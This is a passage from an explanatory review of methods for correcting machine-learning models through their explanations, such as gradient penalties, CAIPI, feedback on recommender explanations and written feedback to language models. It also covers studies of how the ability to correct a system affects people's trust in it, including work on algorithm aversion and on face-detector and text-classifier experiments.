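If training reduces the tag's gradient to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.1. The gradient for bone length adds nothing to the penalty, whatever its size. The penalty therefore discourages the network from using the tag but does not train it to use bone length.

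Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on the ordinary digits scored only 55% on this test. Penalising the gradients in the squares returned accuracy to the level for ordinary digits.

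The method can also work with few corrections. In a set of tiny coloured images, two rules gave the right answer, and the network always learned the same one. Marking the pixels for that rule in about 1,000 images made the network switch to the other rule. Fifty marked images (0.2% of the set) were enough if every training batch included some of them.

### Turning a correction into training examples

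Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed explanatory interactive learning as a general framework, along with a method called CAIPI. It leaves the loss alone and changes the training data instead. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example that should be informative, often one it is unsure about.
2. It predicts a label and shows which parts of the example mattered most.
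3. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the irrelevant parts.
4. The program makes copies of the example in which a marked part varies and everything else, including the label, stays the same.
5. It adds the example and the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

Suppose Alice's mail program correctly files "hockey practice moves to monday" under "sports" but lists "monday" as a reason, and Alice marks that word as irrelevant. The program might then add three copies of the message to its training data for each word she marks. Here, the copies would replace "monday" with "tuesday", "thursday" and "friday" but keep the label "sports". Because the day varies while the label stays the same, "monday" becomes a less reliable predictor of the folder.

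Corrections in the form of new training examples can be used with any model that learns from examples, whereas the gradient penalty requires a model with gradients. But the model must also be able to express the correction. On the tiny coloured images, corrections clearly moved a classifier that favours using few inputs towards the intended rule. They had little effect on a classifier that spreads its weight over many inputs, because it could fit the new examples while still using both rules.

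Teso and Kersting also tried the copies on a version of the decoy task that uses pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one extra copy of each training image. With more copies, accuracy exceeded the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. The test favored the method, since a user would have had to correct tens of thousands of images.

### Comparing the methods on planted faults

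*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on the same tasks. Four penalise a model for relying on marked regions but measure that reliance differently. A fifth rewards the model for attending to the right regions, and the sixth adds copies, as CAIPI does. The table shows accuracy on test images. In the skin photographs, the misleading feature was a coloured patch already in some images.

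| Training | Digits with squares | Clothing with squares | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on GradCAM heatmaps | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty using influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Penalty using contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward for the right regions | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
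| Varied copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The best methods brought accuracy almost back to that of models trained on images without squares, which scored 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothing. None of the methods improved accuracy on the skin photographs.

The explanations for the skin photographs did improve. With the gradient penalty, a score for how strongly the gradient heatmap highlighted the patches fell from 33.2% to 16.6%. A researcher who looked only at the heatmaps would have concluded that the correction worked. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the photographs contain other misleading features, because the corrected model's heatmaps revealed dark corners they had not known about. A model that relies on the corners instead of the patches is still using a misleading feature.

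A correction can also fix the explanation more fully than it fixes the model. On the digits, the gradient penalty reduced the highlighting of the square to zero in the gradient heatmap, which is what the penalty measures. But LIME, which estimates the importance of parts of an image by hiding them, still gave the square a score of 32.1%, down from 59.8%. Evaluators should therefore check a correction with an explanation method that was not used in training.

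As a further check, the researchers replaced the correct masks with arbitrary ones, which shouldn't help a method that learns from what people mark. But the penalty based on contextual decomposition raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 percentage points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so its improvement in the table is almost no evidence of the corrections' value. The gradient penalty passed the check, raising accuracy by 3.3 points with arbitrary masks and 19.9 with correct ones.

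### Corrections from a simulated user

The researchers, rather than users, made all of these corrections, generating the masks or copies from their knowledge of where the misleading feature was. Teso and Kersting state that they assumed the corrections were correct and complete. Their experiments included 17 students, who watched a model learn but did not correct it.

A simulated user already knows the fault and never gets tired or overlooks anything. Adebayo and colleagues found that real people often fail to reject a faulty model after seeing its explanations. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' studies left most of the wrong concept values unchanged.

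The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that many methods for removing a misleading pattern depend on knowing about it in advance. But someone who knows exactly where the pattern is may not need explanations. Tao and Shokri point out in *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) that it would be simpler to remove the pattern from the data and train on what is left.

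Some benchmark results answer part of this criticism. When masks covered only part of the square, the gradient penalty recovered nearly as much accuracy on the digits as with complete masks. It also needed only a few dozen corrections. Incomplete masks reduced the gain from varied copies much more, from 20 points to 6.7, because each copy still contained part of the square. So a real user might not have to be thorough, at least with the gradient penalty, but would still have to recognise the fault.

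According to *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026), work on training recommenders with explanations still mostly uses explanations that researchers construct by hand, or scores from automatic evaluation. Neither fully reflects how real users judge the reasons for a recommendation.

### Whether ruling out a wrong reason teaches the right one

Tao and Shokri argue that penalizing a model for using the wrong reasons does not teach it the right one, since many other wrong reasons may remain. They also think it is easier to point to the right reason than to list every mistake a model could make. They expect the penalty to interfere with training, because the change that would improve the model's explanation may be the opposite of the one that would improve its label predictions.

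Their own method separates the two goals by alternating between two training stages. The first trains the network on labels as usual. The second shows the network only the region that contains the reason for the label, such as a bird's beak, and adjusts an added layer so that the whole image produces similar internal features.

They compared this with ordinary training and the gradient penalty on three tasks: deciding whether a triangle points up or down, telling drawings of foxes (triangular heads) from drawings of cats (round heads), and distinguishing two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. They trained 30 models for each condition, mostly on small samples. The gradient penalty rarely did better than labels alone.

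To find out whether the models had learned the intended rule, the researchers tested them on new shapes that follow it. Models trained on foxes and cats had to classify heads shown without bodies. Models trained on triangles had to say which way a slice from the middle of a triangle was pointing. The table shows the average accuracy of models trained on equal numbers of each class.

| Training set | Images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-stage method |
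|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes and cats | 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| Foxes and cats | 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| Triangles | 10 | 56.1% | 56.5% | 71.0% |
| Triangles | 100 | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

This is good evidence that the penalty is a poor way to teach a rule from a small sample, but weaker evidence against using it to remove a known fault, which it does well in the decoy tests. Tao and Shokri cite Friedrich and colleagues as confirming that such methods often do no better than labels alone. That is true for the skin photographs, but on the two decoy tasks the methods beat labels alone in 11 of 12 comparisons.

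An experiment by Ross and colleagues also complicates the objection. When they penalised every pixel of the tiny coloured images except the four corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, whereas it needed almost 10,000 without the penalty. A mask that covers everything irrelevant identifies the right reason. Such a mask is easy to draw on a 25-pixel image but much harder to draw on a photograph, where the right reason may depend on shape or context.

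Showing a model the right reason isn't enough either. In the benchmark, the method that rewards attention to the right regions scored 58.2% on clothing, no better than a model without corrections, because it could still use the squares. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method also can't force a model to use only the highlighted reason. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining feedback about right reasons with feedback about wrong ones.

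Marking reasons also costs more than labelling. Tao and Shokri give prices of 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box on it, so an image with both costs as much as four labels. Their method needed between a third and a tenth as many images to reach the same accuracy, and it saves money over most of that range, whenever it needs fewer than a quarter as many. For a rare disease with few images to label, it could be worthwhile even when it costs more.

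### Corrections from real people

Real users have improved models in several studies, usually by giving simpler feedback than a mask. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) let people switch off hidden features that looked irrelevant in a neural text classifier. This improved classifiers trained on flawed data, including biased datasets and datasets that differed from the texts they would later classify.

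In *ELIXIR*, Ghazimatin, Pramanik and colleagues (2021) collected feedback from 25 master's students on the explanations given by a film and book recommender. The recommender might suggest *Fight Club* because a student liked *Seven Years in Tibet*, which also stars Brad Pitt, and *Pulp Fiction*, which is also violent. A student who likes the actor but not the violence can approve of the first similarity and reject the second, without having to name either.

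Each student listed 50 films they liked and received 30 recommendations, each explained by five films from their list. The program learned from their reactions to pairs of a recommended film and a film used to explain it, then made new recommendations, which the students rated. Students liked 37% of its new top five when it had learned only from likes and dislikes of the recommended films, and 59% when it had learned from the same number of reactions to pairs. For books, the figures were 34% and 53%.

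These are large gains on new items, as judged by the people who gave the feedback. But the explanations may account for only part of them. The researchers also had students react to pairs that each combined a recommendation with one of the least similar films on the student's list. With five pairs per recommendation, students liked 50% of the top five after reacting to these unrelated pairs and 51% after reacting to the explanations. The gap was wider when the program also used ratings of single films, at 49% for unrelated pairs and 54% for explanations. The comparison with single-film ratings was also a weak test, because this type of recommender can't learn from a dislike of a single film. Each student spent about 14 hours on films alone, which few customers would do.

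A user can also correct a program that a large model has written. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), 20 experienced soccer players taught tactics to a virtual player. They wore a headset, acted out a move and described it aloud. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, turned each demonstration into a program. The system then showed the program's logic as a flow chart and performed the tactic, giving its reasons aloud. Participants could point to a mistake and explain what should happen instead, and the model rewrote the program.

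Sixteen people gave one round of feedback, three gave two and one gave none. Each participant drew a flow chart of what they had intended. Completeness, the share of the chart's steps and links that appeared in the program, rose by 16.68% on average. Correctness, which participants scored by watching the virtual player, rose by 6.87%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The average for completeness covers only 12 of the 20 participants. Kim and colleagues explain only one of the eight exclusions, a person whose program had perfect scores before and after. If the other seven also saw no change, the average for all 20 would be about 10%. The study also didn't include a comparison with a program that the model had rewritten without feedback, so some of the change could be due to chance.

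Seven participants saw no improvement on either measure. In four cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system didn't show which one, so the participant couldn't correct it. In two others, the model deleted parts of the program that the participant wanted to keep. One participant ended their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short.

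People can also run out of useful corrections. In the pilot study for CoExplain, the editor for decision rules, Chen and colleagues let participants change their rules after seeing real cases and the correct answers. Most revised them several times but still struggled to reach satisfactory accuracy. One gave up on her rules after four rounds and started again.

### Written corrections to large language models

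Users of a large language model usually correct it in words, for example by pointing out that the third step of a calculation is wrong and asking it to try again. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that the flagship models of early 2026 struggled to use such feedback on hard reasoning tasks.

In one study, researchers treated learning from feedback as a separate skill and trained models on exchanges in which a teacher criticises an attempt. A model trained this way did nearly as well over several turns as one about ten times its size. Training on mathematics problems also improved its use of feedback in coding, puzzles and solving mazes. When the researchers also trained the model to predict the teacher's criticism, it could correct itself without a teacher.

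This shows that developers can make a large model much more responsive to correction, but not that a user's correction improves the model for later use. In-context learning takes place within a conversation, so the next one starts without the correction unless the system stores it. The criticism also came from a teacher, whereas ordinary users editing an explanation may be wrong about where the reasoning failed.

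### How corrections do harm

A mistaken user can make a model worse, and the damage depends partly on the method. With arbitrary masks, the influence-function penalty lowered accuracy by 22 points on the digits and 37 on clothing, while the gradient penalty did no harm. Real mistakes may do more damage than arbitrary ones because they tend to follow a pattern, such as a common misconception about heart disease. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to copies based on doubtful corrections, which would limit the harm but also weaken good corrections.

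Even a sensible edit can cause overfitting, in which a model fits the examples it has seen but does worse on new ones. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer studied people who chose which features a program should use to judge whether a text was positive or negative. In experiments and simulations, these choices did not improve the model on average and could make it worse on new texts. Users of such tools see only a few cases at a time, and a change that fixes those cases may not work for others.

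Explanations can contribute to this problem. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) points out that when a program shows people its training data, or statistics from it, their feedback may repeat that information and the program may treat it as new. Suppose four of Alice's first five hockey messages happen to mention Monday. Her program lists "monday" as a sign of sports mail, and she raises its importance because it sounds plausible. The program has now counted the same coincidence twice. Daee and colleagues reduced the problem by estimating how much of a person's answer came from what the program had shown them and how much from their own knowledge. This improved predictions in a study with 48 participants.

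Stopping a model from using a bad reason can also make it less accurate if it has too little data to learn a better one. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, penalising a network for relying on the corners of coloured images lowered its accuracy until it had enough examples to learn the remaining rule, which was probably harder.

Rejecting every correction that lowers accuracy on held-back data can rule out good corrections, because that data usually comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same misleading patterns. On Decoy MNIST, the faulty network scored 99.6% on the training images, where the squares indicated the answer, while a network that relied on the digits themselves scored 98% on ordinary images. A developer who tested on more images with informative squares would probably reject the correction that fixes the model. The pneumonia model has the same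 problem, since ignoring the asthma pattern would probably make it less accurate on the hospital's past records. A fair test requires cases in which the misleading pattern is absent or no longer predicts the answer, and someone has to suspect the pattern before they can collect them.

A correction to a shared model also affects people who didn't make it. Suppose Alice's whole company uses one mail classifier, and she marks "Bob" as irrelevant because he writes to her about both hockey and work. Her colleague Dan hears from Bob only about their project, so for him the name reliably indicated project mail. After retraining, some of that mail may go to the wrong folder, with no explanation on Dan's screen. Teso and colleagues warn that uninformed feedback can compromise a model's quality, but Alice's correction could make the model worse for Dan even though she is well informed about her own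 mail.

Ghazimatin and colleagues' recommender avoids this by storing each person's corrections separately. It describes every film with a list of numbers that all users share, and learns a second list for each user from their feedback. It adds the two lists when it compares films for that user, so a student who rejects violent films doesn't change what anyone else sees. The same separation would keep Alice's edit from affecting Dan's mail. But it would be a poor design for the X-ray model, because a radiologist who corrected the model's use of the hospital tag would fix it only for herself.

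## What being able to correct a system does to trust

Correcting a system can change how much people trust it, even if the correction doesn't change the system. Trust and satisfaction don't reliably measure scrutability, though researchers often treat an increase in either as a sign that a control is good. Suppose Alice's mail program files 80% of her messages correctly. If she thinks the figure is 98%, she will stop checking and lose messages, and if she thinks it is 40%, she will file everything by hand. Being able to correct the program helps her if it brings her estimate closer to 80% or makes the program better. Researchers use the term "calibrated trust" for trust that matches a system's quality.

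Calibration also matters for individual cases. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which concerns AI analysis of skin lesions, points out that researchers often measure trust as a general attitude. Measuring calibration requires comparing people's judgments with the system's performance on particular cases. Someone who rates their trust in a diagnostic app at a sensible five out of seven may still believe it about the images it gets wrong.

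Because of doubts about questionnaires, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how often people relied on an AI system. But relying on a system more often helps only when the system is right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people coped best with an AI model's wrong predictions in the conditions they preferred and trusted least. A designer who chose by trust ratings would have rejected those conditions.

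### Control makes people more willing to use a model

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many then choose the human, even after seeing the algorithm do better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use the algorithm.

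In the first study, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, but the researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule half the forecasts.

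The amount of control hardly mattered in a second study with 816 people. When people couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of five, and 68% with a limit of two. An adjustment of two percentiles does little to reduce an average error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control even if it was too little to fix the model's mistakes. They also preferred having some control over human forecasts. In a supplementary study, letting people adjust another person's forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who used them from 21% to 41%.

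A third study tested 818 people after they had used the model. Those who had been able to adjust its forecasts were more satisfied, and 30% of them chose to use the model without any changes in the next round, compared with 12% of those who had not. But the second group had not yet made any forecasts of their own, so they hadn't learned how inaccurate theirs might be.

The second round also shows how accurate each method was:

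| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Use the model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Adjust the model freely | 20.3 |
| Use only one's own forecasts | 24.5 |

People chose their method from the options they had, so differences in the results may partly reflect who chose each method. Small edits apparently did little harm, while unrestricted ones tended to make the forecasts worse. Control was useful mainly because it made people willing to use a model that forecast better than they did, but it could just as easily make them willing to use a bad one.

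The participants also had no explanation of how the model worked, and their edits changed its outputs but not the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) is a follow-up that used a model whose reasoning people could see. It concludes that a tangible sense of control may do more to overcome aversion than revealing how a model works. If so, acceptance is very weak evidence of scrutability, because people may accept a model without examining it.

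### Inspection and control tested separately

In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) separately tested the effects of letting users see how a system works and letting them change it. Their program, TasteWeights, recommended bands based on what a person and their friends had liked on Facebook. It gave each friend a weight according to how much their tastes overlapped with the user's, and scored a band by adding the weights of the friends who liked it. For example, if Ana (0.4) and Ben (0.3) like one band and Cal (0.6) likes another, the first band scores 0.7 and the second 0.6. If the user lowers Ben's weight to 0.1, the first band's score drops to 0.5 and the second ranks higher.

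The 267 participants first adjusted the weights given to either their friends or the bands they liked, or skipped this stage. They then saw either a plain list of ten recommendations or a graph linking the recommendations to their friends and the bands they had liked.

Both the graph and the controls made the system seem easier to understand. People who found it easier to understand felt more in control, and people who felt more in control thought the recommendations were better and were more satisfied. The graph therefore increased perceived control indirectly, although people couldn't use it to change anything. The links between people's answers are correlations, so they don't prove which feeling caused which.

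Control made little difference to how people rated individual bands. The average was 3.27 stars out of five without control, 3.38 for people who had adjusted their friends' weights and 3.15 for those who had adjusted the bands' weights. Ratings were therefore higher with only one of the two controls, although Knijnenburg and colleagues describe them as having increased. People who already knew more of the recommended bands thought the recommendations were better but were less satisfied with the system, probably because they had discovered less new music.

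The researchers had people adjust the weights before seeing the graph, to keep the two effects separate. This meant that nobody could notice a problem in the graph and then fix it. The researchers call that combination scrutability and left it for later work.

### When correcting lowers trust

Fixing a system's mistakes can also make people think less of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review 90 images that the participants believed a face detector had marked. The researchers had drawn the boxes around faces by hand, and in 18 images they deliberately missed a face or boxed something else.

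All participants judged whether the system had marked each image correctly. About half also had to correct its mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. In both groups, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

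People who corrected the system trusted it less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, whether or not it was improving. These effects were modest, with correcting accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers had expected corrections to increase trust when the system improved. People noticed whether the system was getting better or worse, but this had no significant effect on their trust. That isn't necessarily a failure of calibration, since everyone saw 18 mistakes in total. But a detector whose accuracy has risen to 90% should be trusted more in future than one whose accuracy has fallen to 70%.

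Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the mistakes better because they had spent time fixing them. They also mention a simpler possibility, that people found the extra work annoying. The study's design leaves room for a third explanation. People who made corrections also believed they were training the system, so they may have expected more from it.

### Explanations with and without a way to respond

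*No Explainability without Accountability*, by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), reports two experiments in which giving feedback sometimes increased trust. Participants, asked to imagine sorting their boss's email, reviewed 20 messages that a program had labelled "hockey" or "baseball". Half saw an explanation that highlighted the three most influential words. In each half, some people gave the program no feedback, some confirmed or corrected its labels, and others told it which three words it should have used.

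The program didn't use any feedback during the experiments, but people who gave feedback knew the program was supposed to use it afterwards. The researchers later applied the feedback to see what difference it would have made. They used a weak model in the first experiment and a strong one in the second, with about 180 people in each.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
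| Accuracy after corrected labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy after suggested words | 86.2% | 95.8% |
| Effect of explanations on trust | Lower | No clear overall effect |
| Effect of giving feedback on trust | Higher | No clear overall effect |

With the weak model, explanations made people more frustrated, and giving feedback made them less frustrated. The worst experience was seeing an explanation without being able to respond. With the strong model, people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who could neither see an explanation nor give feedback.

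Explanations helped people calibrate their trust by worsening their opinions of the weak model and improving their opinions of the strong one. When people gave reasons for their frustration ratings, 81% of those who had seen explanations described the weak model as not good enough, compared with 26% of those who hadn't. For the strong model, 80% of people with explanations called it good enough, compared with 65% without. A designer who wanted to maximise trust would remove the explanations from the weak model, but that would make people's trust less well calibrated.

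It is harder to say whether the extra trust from giving feedback was justified. The weak model would have improved by 7 to 10 percentage points, so people had some reason to expect better results. But many expected improvement whether or not they gave feedback. Among those who gave the weak model none, 53% thought it would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong.

Feedback could also affect trust and perceived accuracy differently. People who suggested words to the weak model trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but they gave lower ratings to its current ability to tell the two sports apart. They may have thought the model was poor but would soon improve, which was roughly true.

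### Plain errors and matters of opinion

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), is the most direct attempt to explain these conflicting results. They propose that correcting a system lowers people's opinion of it when they are fixing a factual error, such as a missed face, but not when they are expressing a judgment or preference.

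Experiment 1 used the face detector again, with accuracy fixed at 80%. Its design separated the effect of correcting the detector from the effect of believing that it was learning. Some of the 107 participants corrected the boxes, and others only said whether the detector was right about each image. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would update after each round and told the rest that their answers were for quality control.

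People who corrected boxes thought the system had changed for the worse, compared with people who only judged the images. What the researchers had told participants about learning made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the correctors in 2020 were disappointed that the system didn't learn from them, because the people told about updates were only mildly convinced. On average, they rated their agreement that the system used their feedback correctly at 4.7 out of 7.

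The paper's abstract goes further and says that correcting lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That describes the 2020 experiment, but in Experiment 1, where the system never improved, the difference in trust was not significant and the difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. Experiment 1 also reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication. With only about 27 people per group, it could easily have missed a real effect.

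Experiments 2 and 3 replaced the images with passages from history and computer science textbooks. A simple classifier named the subject of each passage and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its choice. The researchers gave it faults that people could notice, such as reversing its evidence for "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" so that these words counted towards history. It classified 80% of the passages correctly in each of three rounds.

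One group gave the system no feedback. Another corrected its choice of subject and rated its five words. The third did the same and replaced the words with their own, ranked by importance. The researchers told both feedback groups that the system was learning from them, although it never changed.

Experiment 2 had 144 online workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. Experiment 3 had 94 computing students and varied the order of the rounds. The table gives p-values, the probability of differences at least this large if the type of feedback had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

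| | Experiment 1: faces | Experiment 2: text | Experiment 3: text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of feedback type on estimated accuracy | p = 0.050, reported as not significant | p = 0.389 | p = 0.422 |
| Effect on trust | Not significant | p = 0.431 | p = 0.226 |
| Effect on how relevant the words seemed | Not measured | p = 0.619 | p = 0.430 |
| Change in estimated accuracy between first and last round, all groups | Fell | Rose | Rose |

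Editing the explanation had no detectable effect on trust in either text experiment, although the researchers' comparison with more popular kinds of control might suggest that it would raise trust. People in every group came to believe that the classifier was improving when it wasn't. In Experiment 3, they also thought its highlighted words had become more relevant.

That last result is a calibration failure unrelated to making corrections, because people who gave no feedback showed it too. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning. If they are right, people can come to accept a faulty model simply by seeing its readable explanations repeatedly.

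### Whether memorable errors explain the difference

According to Honeycutt and colleagues, correcting an obvious mistake makes users remember it, while choosing words feels more like teaching the system to think as they do. This is plausible, but none of the experiments measured what people remembered. The three experiments also can't show that correcting affects trust differently in the two kinds of task, because correcting had no significant effect on trust in any of them. The evidence that correcting obvious errors lowers trust comes mainly from 2020.

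The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within a single experiment. The tasks also differed in other ways. The text task came with explanations, whereas a box around a face is part of the detector's answer. People had to redraw boxes only when the detector was wrong, but they could improve the word list for any passage, including those the classifier got right. For that reason alone, their effort on the text task may have drawn less attention to the classifier's mistakes, even if every choice of word had been objective.

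Some other evidence fits this account poorly. Correcting whether emails were labeled as hockey or baseball increased trust in Smith-Renner and colleagues' weak model, even though those labels are matters of fact. Choosing important words, which is more a matter of opinion, lowered the model's perceived accuracy. The forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies were predicting students' test scores, which have one right answer, although Honeycutt and colleagues count these studies among those in which people expressed preferences. The forecasters didn't know the right answer when they made their edits, so trust may depend on whether people can see that they are fixing a mistake.

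A direct test would keep the task the same and vary only whether the correction has a right answer. With the textbook classifier, one group could replace the highlighted words with the ones they found most telling. Another could replace them with words from a printed glossary, where each choice is either right or wrong. Both groups would see the same passages and explanations and make the same number of edits. Each would need a comparison group that only read the results. Afterwards, everyone would estimate the classifier's accuracy and pick out the passages it misclassified. The account predicts that only the glossary group would underestimate the classifier's accuracy, because its members would remember more of the mistakes.

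Even this would leave out two features of ordinary use, and Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments lack both. Alice corrects her mail program only when she wants to, and her corrections change it. In studies of systems that do learn, it is often unclear whether people came to trust the system because they had corrected it or because it improved. Researchers could separate the two by pairing each person who makes corrections with someone who sees the same outputs, improvements included, but corrects nothing.
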